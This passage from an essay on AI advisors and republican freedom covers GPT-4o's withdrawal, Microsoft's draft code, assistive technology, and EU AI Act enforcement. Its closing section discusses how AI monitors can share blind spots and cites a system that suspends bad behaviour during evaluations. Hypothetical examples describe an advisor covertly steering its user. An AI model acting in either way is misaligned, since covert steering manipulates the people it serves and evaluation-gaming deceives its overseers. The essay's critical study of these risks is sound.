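Hamilton gives two replies to this objection. The first is that avoiding advertisements based on data Google collects through services such as email would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, which few people can manage. The second is that people who leave a platform still live under politicians and laws influenced by other people's use of it. The first reply doesn't easily apply to chatbots, since many people can do without one or switch to another in minutes. The second is about political power, so it doesn't show that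 a company has power over the personal wishes of someone who has left.

Leaving GPT-4o was much harder for some users than for others. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change things). Relatively few of the posts described moving to another service. People who had spent a lot of time fitting the model into their work would have had to start again. Those who saw it as a companion often thought the companion existed only in that model. One of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." However, people who switched without regret had little reason to post under the campaign's hashtag, so the posts can't show how many users found leaving easy.

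Users could also leave ChatGPT and keep GPT-4o. Willison pointed out that software developers could still access the model, so people might turn to other companies' apps that used it. But OpenAI could withdraw the model from those apps too.

More competition among advisors would help in some respects. Suppose the user could choose among ten equally good advisors and move all her records from one to another in an afternoon. No company could easily overcharge her or impose changes she disliked, because she would leave. She would depend less on each company, so by Maas's measure each would dominate her less. A republican should welcome this improvement in her position.

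But she would still have to use one of the ten, and whichever she chose might be able to steer her without her noticing. Competition would protect her from hidden steering only if someone could discover it and tell her. Leaving would also get harder as she came to rely on an advisor that knew her well, unless she really could take what it knew about her to another advisor.

### Rules a company makes for itself

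A company could instead promise to use its power well. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it intends to guide its models from 2027. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) says the code limits the behaviour of the company's own MAI models. The draft aims to keep superintelligence under meaningful human control, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). THE Journal reported that it would require the models to accept being shut down.

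In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls the code a constitution of sorts. But a constitution usually restrains those in power because they can't rewrite it on their own. Unless someone outside Microsoft gains a say over its code, the code is more like house rules that a slave master writes for himself and posts where his slaves can read them. The slaves are better off if he follows the rules, and they can see when he breaks them. But he can withdraw the rules whenever he likes, so on the republican view the slaves are still unfree.

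Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* links to a public consultation on the draft, where people can point out mistakes. The company may well take their advice, but Maas warns that people who take part in designing AI usually can't force developers to act on what they say, and argues that participation needs legal "teeth". Until then, people who respond to the consultation know what they are being asked, but are otherwise in much the same position as the users who gave GPT-4o a thumbs up.

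It also matters who controls the model. A model that always obeyed its maker's staff and let them shut it down would answer much of Sparrow's worry about a machine that nobody can stop. But its obedience would also make it easier for the staff to steer its users if they decided to. A code could forbid such steering, but the company could later change the code. The advisor's user would be less dominated only if the people in control included her or someone who answered to her.

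Users can only partly rely on a company's own rules, as OpenAI's conduct illustrates. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the April update went out. The rule did not prevent the mistake, but it gave OpenAI a public standard to judge it by. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" made some difference, since GPT-4o's users got fifteen days in 2026 after getting none in 2025. But OpenAI decided for itself that fifteen days was enough, and in May it gave o3's users ninety.

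Even a sensible decision under such rules can leave a company with power that others can't check. Hamilton describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and how OpenAI blocked his access to end the bid. Most people would probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't be mayor, but a private company tried to stop the campaign, and neither Miller nor the voters had any control over its decision.

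A republican can still see some value in these promises. Breaking a public promise usually harms a company more than breaking a private one, because customers, journalists and its own employees can cite the promise. If the prospect of that harm is serious enough, it starts to work as an external check, and since domination comes in degrees, it may reduce the company's power somewhat. This works best when outsiders can see whether the company has kept its word. Anyone can count fifteen days, but the advisor's user couldn't tell from her own conversations whether a company had kept a promise never to steer her.

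## People who depend on help but set its terms

Users who rely on a company's promises still depend on the company, but under relational theories dependence is not objectionable in itself. Oshana objects to the lord's control over the serf's life, not to the serf's need for a protector. Disabled people often know from experience that help can increase or reduce their control over their lives. Research on the technology they use can therefore show what makes the difference.

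### Who acts and who sets the terms

Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, reviewed research on the social side of assistive technology, such as speech devices. They searched leading computing journals and conferences for work published between January 2011 and June 2025, narrowed 8,731 results to 605 relevant papers, and chose 90 for close analysis. The first author drew 362 concepts from these papers and sorted them into 46 codes and then six themes. Because the team favoured papers with substantial material on independence and mutual reliance, the review can't show how common any experience is, but it is better evidence of the different forms help can take.

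Many of the papers equated autonomy with doing things unaided. Silva and colleagues studied smartwatches meant to make children more autonomous. The watches reduced parents' involvement even when the children preferred to work with their parents. Jang and colleagues separate two things that designers of such devices confuse: whether a person acts alone or with others, and whether she has the authority to choose this and set the terms. They call her authority "recognized" if other people and institutions uphold it, and "conditional" if outsiders dictate the terms. The table gives an example of each combination, from studies by Chen, Janicki, Smolansky and Li and their colleagues.

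| | Others set the terms (conditional) | The person sets the terms (recognized) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | People who don't use their voices in social virtual reality become isolated, because the platforms favour speech | People with chronic illnesses can step back and rest without losing later support, because institutions offer quiet spaces and flexible pacing |
| Acting with others | Families seeking technology for disabled children wait months for insurers, who may refuse anything they don't consider "evidence-based" | People who stutter can signal in video meetings that they haven't finished, and a delay stops fluent speakers from jumping back in |

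Both examples in the right-hand column are partly aspirations. Janicki and colleagues used imagined arrangements to explore where institutions allow rest, and the people who worked with Li and colleagues proposed features for future software. But the review also describes control that people already have. Zolyomi and colleagues found that people who depend heavily on speech devices decide which one to use and when, switching between a waterproof one for swimming, a wearable one for moving around and a desktop system for longer writing.

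Jang and colleagues conclude that dependence is a lack of power over the terms, rather than the opposite of acting alone. The isolated person in virtual reality is therefore dependent even though nobody is helping him. They think what matters is who sets the terms, by what standards, and what recourse a person has if someone breaks them.

Recourse seems to matter even more than their matrix suggests. They cite a study by Coverdale and colleagues, who describe how an institution's support may collapse when its one champion of accessibility leaves. While that person is there, a disabled student may get everything she asks for, on her own terms. But if she gets it only because of that person's good will, her position is much like that of the slave with a kind master. For her authority to be secure, someone must be obliged to uphold it after the champion leaves.

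A person also shouldn't always set the terms alone, because they can affect others. A delay in a video meeting restricts the fluent speakers, and an insurer that spends other people's premiums has some reason to ask for evidence. In such cases, people need a fair share in making the rules and a way to contest decisions, which is roughly what Pettit asks of a state. The user of the AI advisor has a stronger claim to set the terms alone, because they concern her own career, home and relationships.

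### Forms of control over an advisor

The user already decides when to consult her AI advisor and whether to follow its advice, but she doesn't decide its aims or what it remembers. She also has no recourse if it misuses what it knows. She could have control over these things and still rely on its advice. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) counts consenting to other people's guidance as something a person can do autonomously.

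| Form of control | Power it checks | Power it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Switching advisors | A company's power to impose changes or prices she dislikes | Steering she doesn't notice |
| Consulting several advisors | One advisor's power to decide which facts she hears | Biases and omissions that the advisors share |
| Inspecting and correcting what an advisor stores | Its power to use private or false information about her | What it works out from the current conversation, and persuasion that works on almost anyone |
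| Appeal to an outside body | The company's power to dismiss her complaint | Steering that nobody reports |
| Duties of loyalty | The company's power to use the advisor for its own benefit | Well-meant steering, and breaches that nobody detects |

Jang and colleagues favour assistive technology made of separate parts that people can combine and move between services, such as a turn-holding signal that works in any meeting software. An advisor could work the same way. The user might keep her records in one program and connect it to a language model from any company she chose, which would make it much easier to leave an advisor that had a lot of information about her. But if she gave the new advisor her full records, it could use them to steer her from the first day.

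Correcting an advisor's records would limit what it could do with them. If a user deleted the record of her sister's illness, for example, the advisor could no longer bring up the illness at a well-chosen moment unless the user mentioned it again.

Duties of loyalty would work differently, by governing how the advisor's maker uses its power. A lawyer must put her client's interests before her own and avoid conflicts of interest. If she fails, the client can sue her and her profession can stop her from practising. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that AI systems are not moral agents and so can't have duties, but that the people who design and use them can. On that view, the advisor's maker would owe the duty of loyalty. It could not, for example, take money from an employer to make the employer's jobs sound attractive.

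A duty to serve the user's interests would not be enough. An advisor might sincerely judge that the user would be happier in another city and steer her there for her own good, as a kind master might. Lawyers have a further duty that addresses this problem. They can tell a client that refusing a settlement is foolish, but they must let the client decide. An advisor under a similar duty would have to give its opinion openly and then help the user carry out her own decision. It would also have to volunteer what she needed to know, including the new firm's policy of letting staff work from anywhere.

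These controls work better together. A duty of loyalty has little effect without a court or regulator to enforce it, and an outside body can do more for the user if a second advisor has given her some evidence that the first is steering her.

### The ban on manipulation in European law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, divide the ban into four conditions. All of them must hold:

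1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

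Nobody has to intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers approve of them. But the ban does not cover open persuasion. For example, a language course could use subliminal techniques if it told its students and they freely agreed. Garnett excuses the hypnotist he hires for much the same reason.

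At one point the guidelines seem to cover power that a system has but does not use. They describe a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous exercise, and add that the ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and its provider has not taken suitable precautions. A regulator therefore need not wait for someone to have a heart attack. But the guidelines also require a causal link between the distortion and a technique the system deploys. The user's advisor could deploy such techniques but doesn't, so the ban does not apply.

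The AI Act's ban might not apply even if the advisor did steer her. Suppose it got her to refuse the job by mentioning her sister's illness whenever she was tired. She would still have a decent job and live near someone she loves, so a regulator would struggle to show significant harm to her health or finances. Consumer or data protection law might still forbid what the advisor did, but the ban doesn't cover steering that gives people wishes that aren't their own if those wishes do them no serious harm.

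Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce the Act's bans, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

A newer ban comes closer to restricting power that nobody has used. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems designed to do this and systems that would foreseeably and repeatedly do it because their makers have not added adequate safeguards. Companies may still develop the underlying ability. A similar rule could forbid companies to sell an AI advisor that can covertly steer its users unless it has safeguards against this. The safeguards would have to bind the company as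 well as its customers, since the company itself might want to steer users.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate the makers of general-purpose models, which perform many different tasks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can now also enforce the rules on prohibited practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under *Article 92* in the Commission's online text of the Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, and can demand access to the source code. It can do this to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger on the scale of the whole EU, or when a company's own information isn't enough to show that it complies.

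These powers cover what a model could do as well as what it has done. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* in the same European Commission text lets the Commission ask the company to reduce it. The Commission can also ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. OpenAI's promise of "plenty of notice" and Microsoft's draft code were not binding. A republican should welcome this power even if the Commission seldom acts, because a company that expects inspection has less uncontrolled power. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions as the Commission's "first tool of choice".

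The powers would help the user less directly, because an advisor that changed one woman's mind about a job would be unlikely to endanger the whole Union. She could complain to the AI Office herself. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that individuals can report systems whose maker also built the underlying model, but must give their names and describe the suspected breach in detail. Only companies that build products on someone else's model can use the separate route for complaints about a model maker's own duties, such as assessing systemic risks.

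The Act requires authorities to take individuals' complaints "into account" (*Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, SpringLex, 2024). This lets the user demand more than the slave can of his kind master, but it does not entitle her to a decision. She would also have trouble describing a breach in detail if she had never noticed it.

### When the checks rely on similar AI

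Most of these controls assume that somebody can tell good advice from steering. If the advisor reasons far better than the user, she may read everything it has stored about her, find it accurate, and still have no idea how the advisor will use it. Rost raised this difficulty about governing a superintelligence, but it could arise much sooner for one person and her advisor. She could ask a second advisor, but then she would have to trust that advisor's reasoning.

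An outside body might have the same problem. Inspectors can't read millions of conversations, so they would probably use AI to find suspicious ones, just as Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify conversations with Claude. If the checking system was trained on similar data to the advisor or came from the same company, whatever caused the advisor's behavior might also cause the checking system to miss it.

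Suppose the user's advisor is steering her, and each of two other advisors has an 80% chance of noticing. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 4% chance that both will miss the steering. If both rely on the same model and always make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%. Asking ten more advisors like them might make her feel safer, but it would not reduce that chance. An advisor might also behave well only while someone was checking it. The European Commission's guidelines give an example of such deception, in which a system recognises an evaluation and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends.

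Patients face a milder version of this problem, since few can judge their surgeons' decisions. But they can turn to similarly skilled surgeons, who can also explain to a court what went wrong. Perhaps no human could do the same for a very advanced AI advisor. Still, checking advice doesn't always take as much skill as giving it. If an advisor doesn't mention that a new firm allows remote work, a friend who knows the firm can point this out, however clever the advisor is. Friends would find it much harder to notice an advisor steering someone with true, relevant remarks at carefully chosen moments.

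Other controls don't require anyone to judge the advice. People who use speech devices can switch from one device to another without understanding the software. Similarly, the user of an AI advisor could choose one that keeps no records, ask it only for figures she can look up elsewhere, or wait a month before acting on anything it recommends. Limits like these would reduce its power over her even if it were much cleverer than she is. They would also make it less helpful. An advisor that only reported salaries and rents couldn't warn her about a mistake that neither she nor her friends could see.
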